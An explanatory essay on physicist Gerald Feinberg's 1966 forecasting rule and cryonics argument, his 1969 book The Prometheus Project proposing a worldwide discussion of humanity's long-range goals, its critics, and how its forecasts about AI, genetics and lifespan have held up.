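# Gerald Feinberg's The Prometheus Project (1969): its forecasts of machine intelligence and its plan for choosing humanity's long-range goals

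## Who Gerald Feinberg was and how he forecast

Gerald Feinberg (1933–1992) was an American theoretical physicist who spent most of his career at Columbia University and also wrote about the far future. In his 1969 book *The Prometheus Project: Mankind's Search for Long-Range Goals*, he argued that artificial intelligence, genetic change and much longer lives would soon let people remake human life, and that humanity should first hold a worldwide discussion and agree on what it wants. He had explained his forecasting method three years earlier in a four-page magazine article about freezing the dying. The argument that followed in the magazine's letters column ended on the question that became the book's subject.

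### Physics at Columbia

Feinberg earned his doctorate at Columbia in 1957 under Tsung-Dao Lee. According to the obituary in Physics Today (1993), he joined the Columbia faculty in 1959, became a full professor in 1965 and chaired the physics department from 1980 to 1982.

His best-known result, from 1958, concerned the muon, a particle that behaves like an electron but has about 207 times the mass. Many theorists suspected that a charged particle, the W boson, carried the weak force, which makes muons decay. Feinberg calculated that if the W existed, roughly one muon in 10,000 should turn into an electron and a flash of light. Experimenters had already looked for this decay, and the true rate was below about one in 100 million. Either there was no W, or something was blocking the decay. Feinberg pointed out that the existence of two kinds of neutrino (nearly massless particles that hardly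 interact with matter) could explain the blocking. In the calculation, the muon briefly becomes a W and a neutrino, which then recombine as an electron. They cannot recombine if the neutrino that goes with muons is a different particle from the one that goes with electrons.

Feinberg often gets slightly too much credit for predicting the muon neutrino. In his Nobel lecture, *The First High Energy Neutrino Experiment* (1988), Melvin Schwartz recalled that physicists at first read the 1958 paper as a proof that the W did not exist, with a second neutrino as a loophole. Lee and Chen Ning Yang argued for the two-neutrino interpretation in 1960. In 1962, Schwartz, Leon Lederman, Jack Steinberger and their colleagues tested it at Brookhaven National Laboratory with neutrinos produced alongside muons. If there were only one kind of neutrino, the beam should have produced electrons as often as muons.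 The team counted 29 muons above background and only six showers of sparks that might have been electrons, though even those did not look much like electrons. The result showed that there was a second kind of neutrino.

In 1967 Feinberg published a paper on particles that would always travel faster than light. He named them tachyons, and nobody has found one. Relativity gives a moving particle the energy $E = mc^2/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$. When the speed $v$ is greater than $c$, the square root is imaginary, so the energy is real only if the mass $m$ is imaginary too. *Why time-traveling tachyons probably don't exist* explains that slowing such a particle down to the speed of light would be as hard as speeding ordinary matter up to it.

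In both papers Feinberg asked what the known laws forbid and took seriously whatever they allow. Particle physicists had a half-joking motto for this, which Murray Gell-Mann and others had borrowed from popular culture. Bilaniuk, Brown and colleagues applied it to faster-than-light particles in *More about tachyons*: "Anything that is not forbidden is compulsory." In 1966 Feinberg applied a very similar principle to human history.

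### The forecasting rule

*Physics Today*, the monthly magazine of the American Institute of Physics, published Feinberg's *Physics and Life Prolongation* in November 1966. Feinberg based his forecasting rule on two facts about science: most of the people who had ever worked in it were still alive, and most of its fields were only decades old. He concluded that many limits of present technology would not apply to future technology, and that scientists usually forget this when they forecast. He proposed, as a "good first approximation", that forecasters should expect people to achieve everything "that does not violate known fundamental laws of science". He added that many things that do violate those laws would also happen, presumably because later scientists will revise some of the laws.

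Feinberg argued that experts are too timid in their forecasts because the talents that make a good scientist, such as step-by-step logic and a distaste for wild speculation, get in the way when the question is what people will do by methods nobody has yet thought of. He supported this with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. The explanation is plausible, but Feinberg gave no tally of how past predictions had turned out, and he allowed that Clarke's law may not always hold.

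Feinberg also thought forecasters were too pessimistic about timing. He argued that whatever people can already imagine, even without knowing how to do it, will come fairly soon, and that the things nobody can yet imagine will take longest. For anything imaginable in 1966, he was "inclined to put 200 years as an upper limit", which means 2166, but he did not derive the figure.

Feinberg applied the rule to medicine and predicted that scientists would eventually cure every disease. He also predicted that ageing, if it is a set of chemical and physical changes in the body, would prove controllable and even reversible. He called this a much safer bet than the opposite view.

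### From a cooling formula to the dying patient

Feinberg thought cold could let someone dying in 1966 wait for a cure that might not arrive until 2166. He gave the example of a patient dying of pneumonia in 1920, about twenty years before penicillin treatment.

The physics is a standard formula, the Arrhenius equation, for how the speed of a chemical reaction depends on temperature:

$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-\Delta E/RT}$$

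Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), $R$ is the gas constant, about 2 calories per degree per mole, and $\Delta E$ is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the reaction has to get over. For typical biological processes $\Delta E$ is 10 or 20 kilocalories per mole. To compare a cold body with a warm one, divide the two rates:

$$\frac{\text{rate at } T_2}{\text{rate at } T_1} = \exp\left[-\frac{\Delta E}{R}\left(\frac{1}{T_2} - \frac{1}{T_1}\right)\right]$$

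For the lower barrier, 10 kilocalories, $\Delta E/R$ is 5,000. Cooling from body temperature (310 K) to 80 K, just above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, makes the bracket with the two temperatures about 0.0093, so the product is about 46. Since $e^{-46}$ is roughly $10^{-20}$, the reaction runs a hundred billion billion times slower. Chemistry that takes one second at body temperature would take about three trillion years.

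A body that has to last for a century or two needs to be kept near liquid-nitrogen temperature. At 190 K, a little colder than dry ice, the same reaction slows by a factor of only about $10^4$, so a day's decay takes some 27 years. With the 20-kilocalorie barrier, the factors become $10^{40}$ near liquid-nitrogen temperature and $10^8$ at 190 K.

Storage is the easy part, but the formula doesn't show whether a body can survive being cooled and rewarmed, so Feinberg turned to experiments. Bacteria, yeast and protozoa had survived storage at temperatures down to −190 °C, some of them for years. Animal cells generally died if they were simply cooled below −10 °C and thawed. Then in 1949 Polge, Smith and Parkes found that bird sperm in a 10% glycerol solution could survive freezing and storage at −79 °C. Glycerol also protected many other kinds of cell, though nobody could convincingly explain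 why. Researchers had achieved only partial success with whole organs.

Experiments on whole mammals had been much less successful. In the best results, experimenters cooled golden hamsters, which hibernate, to a deep body temperature of about −2 °C, turning around half of their body water to ice. They held the animals there for up to an hour and rewarmed them with diathermy, which heats tissue electrically. About half recovered and lived a normal lifespan. No hamsters survived long-term when cooled further or held for longer. Rabbits and galagos (small primates) survived for at most about a day after thawing. Feinberg took hope from the fact that none of these experiments had used a protective agent like glycerol.

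Another result mattered to Feinberg because there would be little point in reviving a patient without memories. Researchers trained rats to find food in a maze, then cooled them to just above freezing for an hour or two, until they had no heartbeat and no measurable electrical activity in the brain. After rewarming, the rats still knew the maze. Memory must therefore be stored in a lasting chemical imprint rather than in circulating currents. This is good evidence that memory can survive a pause in brain activity, but it doesn't show that memory can survive freezing, because the rats were never frozen.

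Feinberg thought living patients should wait until the freezing research succeeded, but that it was reasonable to start offering freezing immediately for the newly dead, to some of those who wanted it. He adopted this argument from Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher whose 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality* made the case for cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive and cure them. The argument is that the dead have nothing to lose, that thawing can wait until someone knows how to do it safely, and that freezing does not cost vastly more than a funeral. The historian Patrick McCray, in *Physics at the Frozen Fringe*, calls this a version of Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous prize justifies a modest stake.

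Within about three months, members of the Cryonics Society of California had frozen a retired psychology professor, James Bedford. Time's *Medicine: Never Say Die* reported on the case and noted that no higher animal, nor even a single major human organ, could survive freezing and thawing. The gap between an hour at −2 °C and a century at −190 °C best shows how much Feinberg's argument depended on his forecasting rule. He bridged that gap by assuming that somebody will eventually manage whatever the laws of physics permit, rather than by relying on the experiments.

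### What the rule leaves out

The rule is sound advice against calling things impossible, but it is weaker as a forecast than it looks. Only the 200-year limit makes it testable. Without that limit, "eventually" has no end date, so no failure could count against the rule, and the extra allowance for things that violate known laws means it excludes nothing.

That limit is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's own examples. He began the article with old dreams that were achieved in the 20th century, the transmutation of elements and manned space flight. People had held both for far longer than 200 years, as they had the dream of abolishing ageing and death, which was still unfulfilled. Feinberg could reply that the limit should be counted from 1966 because science now moves so much faster. That may be right, but the figure then depends entirely on science keeping up that speed, and the history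 he cites can't confirm that it will.

The rule leaves out cost and demand, which is why the analogy with particle physics fails. A particle process that no law forbids has some probability of happening, but a technology also needs people who want it enough to pay for it. Feinberg wrote that a great many people, not only the incurably ill, would be quite willing to try freezing, but he gave no evidence for this. By McCray's account, Feinberg himself was not frozen when he died of cancer at 58.

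"Everything possible will be done" also cannot be literally true of what societies do. A society could freeze everyone who dies or ban the practice, but it cannot do both at once. The phrase makes sense only as a claim about what people will become *able* to do, and it leaves open which of those abilities they will use.

### The letters of early 1967

Readers of *Physics Today* took up that question almost at once. They mostly accepted that freezing might work. Ephraim Fischbach (1967), in *Prolongation of life*, raised the main technical worry, that ice speeds up some biological reactions, but thought it could be overcome. In the same January issue, Victor Grob agreed that mankind would one day eliminate ageing and death, but doubted that religious and social institutions could change fast enough to regulate births before people ran out of food and standing room.

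The February letters, published as *How long to live* (Gouras and Sowers, 1967), took opposite views. Peter Gouras, a physician, found the reasoning compelling and thought a concerted effort might solve the problem "within our lifetime". Arthur Sowers was dismayed. He thought Clarke's law could be used to justify almost any research programme. His concern was the effects an idea would have once it was public, whether or not it could be made to work, and he held its originator morally responsible for them. He warned that large numbers of perfectly healthy people might want to be frozen just to reach a better century.

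Feinberg (1967) replied in March in *More about longevity*. He said that the puzzling reactions in ice occurred at around −20 °C, and that experiments with frozen cells seemed to fit the expected slowdown at much lower temperatures. He also estimated the cost for the worst case, in which everyone who dies is stored for 100 years. At $5,000 for preparation and $50 a year for upkeep, each body would cost $10,000. If about one person in a hundred dies each year, that comes to $100 a year for each living person, or perhaps 2% of gross product in a country like the United States. The arithmetic is correct given these assumptions, but it leaves out the cost of reviving anyone and covers only half of the 200 years that Feinberg had allowed for the cures to arrive. Storage for the full 200 years would raise the annual cost to $150 per living person.

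Feinberg's more important reply was to the moral charge. He wrote that a thing is not desirable just because it is feasible, but that scientists should not hide what is possible, because nobody can decide what to do without knowing the options. He thought the responsibility belonged to all of mankind, which had to decide as a group, and he called leaving it with the originator of an idea "the worst form of technocracy".

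Sowers had more of a case than Feinberg admitted in his reply. Besides informing readers in the 1966 article, Feinberg had called for an energetic research programme and backed offering the option to some people at once, before mankind had decided anything. Still, his reply fills a gap in his forecasting rule. If people will eventually be able to do nearly everything that physics allows, the future depends on what they choose, and Feinberg did not think anyone could settle such choices conclusively "until the human race decides upon what goals it wishes to accomplish".

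His letter ends with that line. Two years later he published *The Prometheus Project*. According to *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021), its final chapter outlines a global democratic process for making the decision.

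## What The Prometheus Project forecast and proposed

Doubleday published Feinberg's *The Prometheus Project* as a 215-page hardback priced at $4.95. The book carries the year 1968 but a 1969 copyright, so catalogues and reviewers give either date. It also came out as an Anchor Books paperback, and in 1971 Feinberg reused the title for a four-page article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*.

Lewis Branscomb, a physicist who had just become head of the US National Bureau of Standards, reviewed the book in *Physics Today* in November 1969, under the title *The need for long-range goals*. He disliked the proposal but quoted Feinberg at length, so the review is a good record of the argument. His paraphrases are less reliable, since a more sympathetic reader might have stated some of the claims more cautiously.

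Feinberg defined a long-range goal, the book's central term, as "some desired future state of affairs" that would take an effort "lasting over many generations" to reach. The Moon landing of July 1969 would not qualify, because it came only eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Most people who start work on a long-range goal will die before anyone reaches it, so their descendants have to go on wanting it. Branscomb took the definition to imply that one could show in advance that a goal had a reasonable chance of staying valid over many generations.

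### The forecasts

Branscomb lists the developments that Feinberg had in mind as artificial intelligence, genetic manipulation, "greatly increased life span and the like". The dates on record apply to these developments as a group. Branscomb says Feinberg feared that "after a few more decades", or by roughly the turn of the century, they might have changed human life so much that people could no longer look at themselves with detachment. *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions* (Shafer, 1990) reports an interview in which Feinberg recalled predicting important technological developments "in the next 50 years", which would run to 2019. He was speaking two decades after the book came out, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a quotation from 1969 would be.

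Machine intelligence is the least documented of the three. Branscomb mentions it once, in that list, and does not describe the kind of machine, when it would arrive or how it would affect people. Feinberg's 1990 summary of the book does not single it out. According to *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project*, Feinberg foresaw that technologies like AI and genetic engineering would alter "the nature of the human species itself" as well as society. That suggests he expected much more than better calculators, but it does not specify the kind of machine or the year. None of these accounts quotes what Feinberg wrote about machine intelligence in 1969, or gives a forecast of it precise enough to judge right or wrong on its own.

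In 1990 Feinberg told Shafer that "ultra-intelligent molecular computers", together with medical applications, could make the most difference to the most people. Nothing in the record shows that he expected such computers in 1969. In the early 1960s he had read Richard Feynman's talk on building things at the molecular scale, but he soon moved on to other interests and came back to the subject in the mid-1980s through the work of the engineer Eric Drexler.

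Branscomb reports the view that technology "may soon permit irreversible changes in man" through manipulation of both genes and the environment. This forecast gives no specific year, and "may permit" limits it to what people will be able to do, so it comes true once the ability exists, even if hardly anyone uses it. Feinberg hedged in the same way in his 1990 recollection, saying that the new technologies *could* fundamentally alter how people live.

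The forecast of longer life doesn't include a number either. A few decades falls within the 200-year upper limit that Feinberg set in 1966, but the book's urgency depends on the shorter period. If the technologies were two centuries away, several generations could put off the choice without losing anything.

Feinberg was much more definite about hunger and population. He admitted that it is "understandably difficult for many people to become concerned about distant goals" while others are starving and humanity's survival is in question. He responded with another forecast, that "most of our immediate problems will be solved in a relatively short time". He expected the solutions to come from "the march of technology" and from the worldwide spread of the parts of Western culture that had produced high living standards. He called the population crisis "relatively short term" because "some form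 of birth control seems likely to remove that contingency". Branscomb quotes no year for these forecasts.

Without this forecast, it would be hard to justify asking hungry people to discuss the far future. But it fits awkwardly with the forecast of longer lives. In a population of constant size, the number of people $N$ is the number of births each year $B$ times the average lifespan $L$:

$$N = B \times L$$

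If the average lifespan doubles from 70 to 140 years, the population eventually doubles too, unless births fall by half. Victor Grob had raised the same worry in the 1967 letters about freezing the dead. Both forecasts could still come true, but birth control would have to reduce births by much more than was needed to stop the population growth of 1969.

### Why goals had to come first

Feinberg's argument starts from a view of history. For many centuries, human activity disturbed the environment only slightly and had little effect on people's genes. Then technology developed so fast that it made all societies depend on one another, and soon it might let people change themselves permanently. The rest of the argument goes like this:

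1. New technologies may change people in ways that nobody can reverse.
2. People can judge such changes now, but may not be able to after the changes have happened.
3. Science already understands the world well enough for people to choose well.
4. So humanity should choose its goals before it has the technologies.

Feinberg's argument depends most on the claim about judgement. Irreversibility alone may be a reason to wait and learn more, because later generations will better understand what the change involves. Feinberg argues that waiting makes the choice worse because the technologies may change the people who have to make it.

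Suppose, for example, that a genetic treatment makes people less curious and also content to be less curious. Afterwards they will say they are happy with it. This is no evidence that the treatment was a good idea, because the treatment caused the contentment. The problem could also arise gradually. Each generation could approve a small change, and after several generations nobody would see things as the first one did.

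It is less obvious how machine intelligence would have this effect, since a thinking machine need not alter anybody's body or brain. Presumably it would change people by changing how they live. They might, for instance, leave so many decisions to machines that they lose the habit of making them. The mention of environmental manipulation could cover this, but the argument fits genetic change more naturally.

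Even where it fits, the example shows only that altered people might judge badly. Feinberg also needs the much bigger claim that people in 1969 could judge well, and by Branscomb's account he thought them capable of "an objective ethical and moral structure" for dealing with the new technologies. But evolution and upbringing shaped their preferences too, and a European of 1569 would probably have found much of modern life appalling without being right about all of it. Feinberg could argue more modestly that people now should think hard about these changes because they may be the last who can still choose or reject them. That is a good reason to hold the discussion, but it gives them less authority to settle what their descendants should want.

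Feinberg's claim about science answers the other argument for waiting, that people in the future will know more. He wrote that humanity could now be confident that "our choice of goals will not suffer seriously" from gaps in its understanding of the natural world. Without this claim, he would have to weigh the judgement people lose by waiting against the knowledge they gain.

Branscomb thought both claims were false, and the one about science is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's 1966 article, which relied on how young most scientific fields were. If the fields were that immature, it would be odd if scientists already knew enough to guide a choice meant to last for generations. Feinberg might have answered that new discoveries mostly change the means available, and that the choice of goals depends only on broad facts, such as that people evolved, that they die and that their minds depend on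 their brains. This is reasonable for some goals, but less so for one such as making a better kind of mind, since nobody in 1969 knew much about what kinds of mind were possible.

If both claims hold, humanity has a limited period in which to choose its goals well. The period began when scientists knew enough, and it will end when technology has changed people too much. Feinberg thought he was living in it. He also had to assume that people would use the time to reason with one another. He acknowledged this on the last page, where he called the search for goals an expression of his belief in "the existence and power of human rationality".

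### The goal Feinberg preferred

Feinberg himself suggested the goal of "a transformation of man into something very different from what he is now". He wanted this because he thought "the despair of the conscious mind at the recognition of its own finitude" prevents people from finding lasting contentment in their present form "or anything like it".

Longer life alone would not be enough, because someone who lived for a thousand years would still know they were going to die. If the despair comes from awareness of being finite, the remedy has to change either the limits or the mind that is troubled by them. This is presumably why Feinberg ruled out anything like the present human form rather than simply calling for better medicine.

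The argument's weak point is its psychological claim, since plenty of people know that they will die and seem fairly content anyway. Feinberg introduced the claim as "my own feeling" and said he did not know "to what extent my fellow man will agree". Someone could therefore support the Prometheus Project, the worldwide discussion he was proposing, and argue in it against transforming anybody.

Feinberg's own argument gives a reason to be especially careful with this goal. Later generations of ordinary people can reconsider a decision against transformation, but if humanity wrongly decides in favour, the transformed people would have to notice the mistake, and Feinberg did not trust their judgement. A long-range goal also takes many generations to reach, so partly altered people would do much of the work, and they might come to want something else.

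### A discussion among hundreds of millions

Feinberg meant the Prometheus Project to be carried out. He proposed a Prometheus Coordinating Agency (PCA) to start and organise it, and he hoped that an international convention could meet within two years, by about 1971. He accepted that the discussion would take much longer.

Feinberg wanted the project to involve "perhaps hundreds of millions of people" worldwide. Three hundred million participants would have been one in twelve of the roughly 3.6 billion people alive in 1969. He acknowledged that individuals such as Jesus and Genghis Khan had set humanity's course before, but they had relied on faith or arms, and he wanted people to reach agreement by reasoning together, outside the usual political loyalties. Branscomb describes the plan as "a kind of global town meeting", but does not explain how the PCA would turn hundreds of millions of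 opinions into a goal, or what would happen if large groups wanted incompatible things.

In the book, Feinberg refused to make the plan depend on governments. He gave his reason most clearly in 1990, when Shafer asked whether government should play some role and he replied that the question "assumes we already know what we want to do as a species". Governments might eventually help carry out a policy, but he did not want them to do the larger planning.

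Feinberg did not want to leave the decision to scientists either. Branscomb reports only a practical objection from the book, that relying on scientists and other intellectuals alone would be unworkable. By 1990 Feinberg had added an objection of principle, that scientists almost unavoidably decide with the aim of benefiting science, and what is good for science may not be good for the public. He thought any group that felt it had a stake should take part, and he named organised religion in particular, "as a matter of strategy".

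The agreed goals would then guide decisions about particular technologies. Summing up the book in 1990, Feinberg said that people needed foresight about what human life should be like and about which technologies to foster or avoid. He still expected people to settle many questions case by case, but he wanted a framework so that no individual scientist would have to settle them alone.

Feinberg gave Shafer the example of discovering a way to control ageing. He would want a consensus on the underlying issues before going ahead, and he would be inclined not to publish until he had a better idea of what people should do with the discovery, because once a method is known somebody will use it. He called this a purely personal view. It differs greatly from his 1967 letter, in which he said that scientists should not hide what is possible. The two positions are compatible if a scientist can tell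 the public that ageing can be controlled without revealing the method. That may be difficult in practice, since other researchers would then have a strong reason to look for the method themselves.

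## How reviewers answered, and what became of the proposal

Branscomb called Feinberg's purposes altruistic and was impressed by his knowledge of earlier philosophers and religious leaders. But Branscomb expected that he and many others would respond to the Prometheus Project with "rampant apathy", a phrase he credited to the satirical songwriter Tom Lehrer. Feinberg had already answered some of Branscomb's objections in the book, and he addressed others in his 1990 interview with Shafer for the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules).

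### Was 1969 a special moment?

Feinberg's case for urgency rested on two claims: that people could judge the new technologies now but not later, and that people already had enough scientific knowledge to choose well. Branscomb wrote in a parenthesis that he believed both claims were false, but gave no reasons. Presumably he thought human judgement was always too limited for any one generation to have a privileged view.

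Branscomb did agree that people badly needed to understand what they were doing to themselves and one another. But he wanted to measure this against what "each individual professes to want for himself and his children", whereas Feinberg wanted a goal for the whole species. Branscomb's standard is much easier to apply, because individuals can want different things without anyone having to choose between them. Feinberg could reply that private choices can still change the species, whether or not anyone intends it, as would happen if most parents chose the same genetic change for their children.

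In 1990 Feinberg still thought time was running out. He told Shafer that for some technologies "it may already be getting to be too late", and that "we've already lost more time than we can afford". These remarks repeat his 1969 warning about the next few decades but don't support it. Neither he nor Branscomb offered evidence on whether people stop being able to judge a technology once they have lived with it. People who grew up with cars can still argue for banning them from city centres, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to remove that ability. Feinberg's case has to rest on technologies that change the people judging them, and in 1969 nobody had seen such a technology used on a large scale.

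### Hunger and poverty

Branscomb predicted that some readers would give up at page 23, where Feinberg set aside hunger and population growth as short-term problems. He commented only that, as a reviewer, he forced himself to keep going.

The science-fiction novelist Philip José Farmer objected to the same forecast. He reviewed the book in *Science Fiction Review* in August 1970. According to the summary in *WORKS reviews* (2003), a web page listing his criticism, he found it hard to take seriously an author who thought science would solve all our present problems within a few years. Feinberg's claim was somewhat weaker, since he wrote of "most" problems and "a relatively short time". Farmer wrote about the far future for a living, so he probably didn't object to the subject itself. Feinberg had included the forecast to justify discussing distant goals, but for these two readers it undermined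 that discussion.

Branscomb offered a better argument against the forecast than his joke, though he was making a different point. He wrote that every American raised in the Judeo-Christian tradition would vote to eliminate ignorance and poverty, and that the country had the wealth and knowledge to do it, yet poverty remained. If he was right about the wealth and knowledge, more technology would not be enough to end poverty, and Feinberg could not count on the "march of technology" to clear the way for a discussion of the far future.

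### Carrying out a goal

Branscomb used poverty to argue that carrying out goals is harder than setting them, and that Feinberg had given this relatively little attention. It is a good example, but it has another possible explanation. Americans who agreed that poverty should end did not agree about who should pay for it or what they would give up, so perhaps they had never really set the goal. Feinberg could have asked the participants in his project to settle such trade-offs as well. But hundreds of millions of people are most likely to agree on a goal when it is vague, and a vague goal postpones the hard arguments until somebody tries to act on it.

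In 1990 Feinberg answered with the framework of agreed goals, but he did not explain what would happen when somebody ignored it. That omission matters in his example of a method for controlling ageing. He would have withheld the method himself, but he was "not prepared to urge this position on others".

An agreement to *avoid* a technology fails if even one capable group breaks it. Suppose that $n$ laboratories could each make the discovery, and that each would independently hold it back with probability $p$. The probability that all of them hold it back is

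$$P = p^n$$

If 20 laboratories are each 95% likely to hold back, the chance $P$ that they all do is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so somebody probably publishes. At 99% each, the chance that somebody publishes falls to about 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real laboratories watch one another and don't decide independently. The best case for Feinberg's project seems to be that a goal people had really agreed on might raise $p$, each laboratory's chance of holding back, though $p$ would have to be very high. An agreement to *pursue* a technology is much less fragile, since it can succeed even if most laboratories take no part.

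### Who would take part

Branscomb also questioned Feinberg's understanding of politics, which he defined as "people acting collectively". He noted that Feinberg's forecast about hunger implied a "spectacular performance" by governments over the next few decades, yet Feinberg would not depend on governments for the Prometheus Project.

In 1990 Feinberg justified excluding governments by saying that humanity did not yet know what it wanted. This is a weak answer to Branscomb, because governments hold elections and referendums partly to find out what people want. Feinberg could have said instead that each government answers to one country and would bargain for that country's advantage.

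Keeping governments out of the planning would not have stopped them from blocking it. Branscomb sarcastically suggested that Feinberg look at how well Moral Re-Armament had done in the Soviet Union and China. The American evangelist Frank Buchman had launched this strongly anti-communist international movement in 1938, hoping to remake the world by reforming people's characters. The comparison is a little unfair, because Moral Re-Armament already had its answers and Feinberg was proposing an open question. But the Soviet and Chinese governments already had an official long-range goal, communism, and would hardly have welcomed a foreign agency inviting their citizens to consider alternatives. The two countries had about a billion people between them, nearly three in ten people alive. Feinberg might still have found the hundreds of millions of people he wanted elsewhere, but he could not then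 have called the result humanity's choice.

Branscomb thought that a religious prophet might have more success than the PCA in getting people to act on a goal. By 1990 Feinberg was calling for the "broadest possible public debate", with organised religion taking part. This was less than Branscomb had in mind, but it partly met his objection. Churches, mosques and temples already had regular contact with hundreds of millions of people, which a new agency would have had to build from nothing.

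### Branscomb's rival goal

Branscomb's last objection was that Feinberg had an unresolved conflict between his faith in human rationality and his wish to transform a mind that despairs at its own finitude. The two don't really conflict, because a person can reason well and still be miserable about dying, and Feinberg was complaining about the misery.

A more serious worry is that nobody is wise enough to redesign humanity. Branscomb said he would not trust himself "or any other mortal" with such a "Frankensteinian project". Feinberg had wondered how far other people would agree with him, and Branscomb answered, "Not one bit", which was the kind of reply the Prometheus Project was supposed to collect.

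Branscomb then proposed a goal of his own: "Keep his options open, and keep variety in the gene pool." He did not defend it at length, but one argument for it is that people who don't know what their descendants will need should avoid choices that their descendants cannot undo. The value of a gene, for example, can depend on where its carrier lives. Two copies of the sickle-cell variant cause a serious blood disease, but a single copy gives considerable protection against malaria. Someone who considered only the disease would want to remove the variant everywhere, and might later regret it.

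This is probably a better goal than Feinberg's for people who doubt their own judgement. It also takes his worry about irreversible change seriously, without relying on his claim that people in 1969 saw more clearly than their successors would. But it still requires hard choices. Some options rule out others, and a world that keeps open the option of transforming people may lose the option of leaving everyone as they are. Variety has a drawback too, since keeping every variant would mean keeping some that cause only suffering.

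Branscomb's goal is also open to his own objection about carrying goals out. The gene pool could lose variety without anyone deciding to reduce it, through millions of separate decisions by parents who all want much the same things for their children. Preventing that would take rules that most countries accepted and kept for generations, and Branscomb did not say who would make them. For the short term he recommended humility, which he thought "very good for keeping the vultures away from" man's liver. He was alluding to the myth in which Zeus punished Prometheus for giving people fire by chaining him to a rock, where a bird ate his liver every day. Feinberg preferred to point out that the name Prometheus means foresight.

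### Other readers

The book got a fair amount of attention, much of it from science-fiction magazines. Frederik Pohl, the editor of *Galaxy*, used Feinberg's title for his editorial in April 1969, and the novelist Joanna Russ reviewed the book in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* that September. *Science* also reviewed it, and *H+ Magazine*, which covered human enhancement, did so much later.

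The physicist Stephen Hsu, who wrote *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project*, had long known Feinberg's work on neutrinos but came across the book only shortly before February 2021. He praised Feinberg's courage in taking up ideas that were much more speculative in the late 1960s than in 2021. Hsu thought Feinberg was right about how far technology would change people, but he did not address whether the proposed worldwide discussion could have worked.

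### What became of the project

There is no sign that anyone ever set up a PCA or called the international convention. Feinberg had hoped the convention would meet by 1971, but that year he was still explaining the idea in a philosophy journal. In 1990 he was urging the Foresight Institute to move the public debate forward as quickly as possible, which suggests that no agency of his own was running one.

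The proposal came closest to finding an institutional home at the Foresight Institute, which had suggested discussion groups on the consequences of new technology from the start and had Feinberg on its advisory board. But that doesn't show that his book inspired the institute. Feinberg had met Eric Drexler years earlier, at the first conference on space colonies, when Drexler was an undergraduate. Feinberg described being influenced by Drexler, saying he joined the board after he read Drexler's work on nanotechnology and Drexler telephoned to invite him.

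The clearest first-hand account of the book's influence comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" for machines that can think as broadly as people do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020), he recalled coming across the book as a boy in the mid-1970s. As he remembered it, Feinberg predicted that within a few decades humanity would create superhuman thinking machines, molecular nanotechnology and human immortality. The United Nations would then send people to every village to explain what was coming, and the whole planet would vote on whether to use it for expanded consciousness or for "rampant consumerism". Goertzel said that this "didn't quite happen".

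This would be a far more specific forecast of machine intelligence than anything Branscomb quoted, but it rests on a memory more than forty years old. Goertzel also placed Feinberg at Princeton and thought he had died in the mid-1980s, but Feinberg worked at Columbia and died in 1992. The role of the United Nations, an organisation of governments, is hard to reconcile with Branscomb's report that Feinberg refused to depend on governments. Goertzel's account is weak evidence of what Feinberg predicted, but much better evidence that the book made a lasting impression on a reader who went on to build AI systems.

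Even for Goertzel, the book was one influence among several. He traced his interest in AI to a robot he saw on *Star Trek* at about the age of three, and he credited a book by Douglas Hofstadter with making him feel he could work on AI himself. He saw Feinberg's themes in his later efforts to democratise technology, including SingularityNET, the AI company he founded. But he found the same ideas in a book the Russian physicist Valentin Turchin wrote in the late 1960s, so people might well have taken them up without Feinberg.

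An organiser like the PCA would also have had great power over the vote that Goertzel described, because the wording of the question would largely have settled the answer. Hardly anyone would vote for rampant consumerism under that name. The number of voters was probably a smaller obstacle. About 150 million people, many of them unable to read, voted in India's 1967 general election, which suggests that consulting hundreds of millions was difficult but possible. However, the Indian voters were choosing among named candidates for a parliament that could make law. A worldwide vote run by the PCA would have had no legal force in any country.

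## How the forecasts have held up

Feinberg mostly forecast what people would become able to do, so the fairest test of his forecasts is whether anyone has done those things. By that test, only the genetic forecast in the 1969 book had clearly come true by December 2026.

| Forecast in the 1969 book | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence will help to transform human life | Too vague to score |
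| Technology may soon permit irreversible genetic changes in people | Met, by 2018 |
| People will have a greatly increased life span | Not met |
| After a few more decades, people may be too changed to see themselves with detachment | Not met |
| Technology and Western culture will soon solve most immediate problems, including hunger | Not met |
| Birth control will probably end the population crisis | Partly met |

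### Machine intelligence

There is no record of Feinberg giving a specific date for machine intelligence in his 1969 forecast. He feared that new technologies might transform people by about 2000, and if he was including machine intelligence, he was too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2000 no program could hold a sensible conversation on a subject its programmers hadn't prepared.

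By late 2026 machines were doing a great deal of intellectual work. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026).

Progress on paid work has been just as fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Machines also do part of the research that improves them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's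 agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Most people in 1969 would surely have called this artificial intelligence, but so far it has changed people's activities much more than people themselves. Stephen Hsu judged the forecast correct in *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project*, but even he wrote in 2021 that these technologies "will alter" the species, not that they had. Hsu, a physicist like Feinberg, was agreeing with the forecast rather than checking it.

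### Genes

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Changes made that early can pass to the next generation, which is enough to meet the forecast that technology "may soon permit irreversible changes in man", although the births came 49 years after the book.

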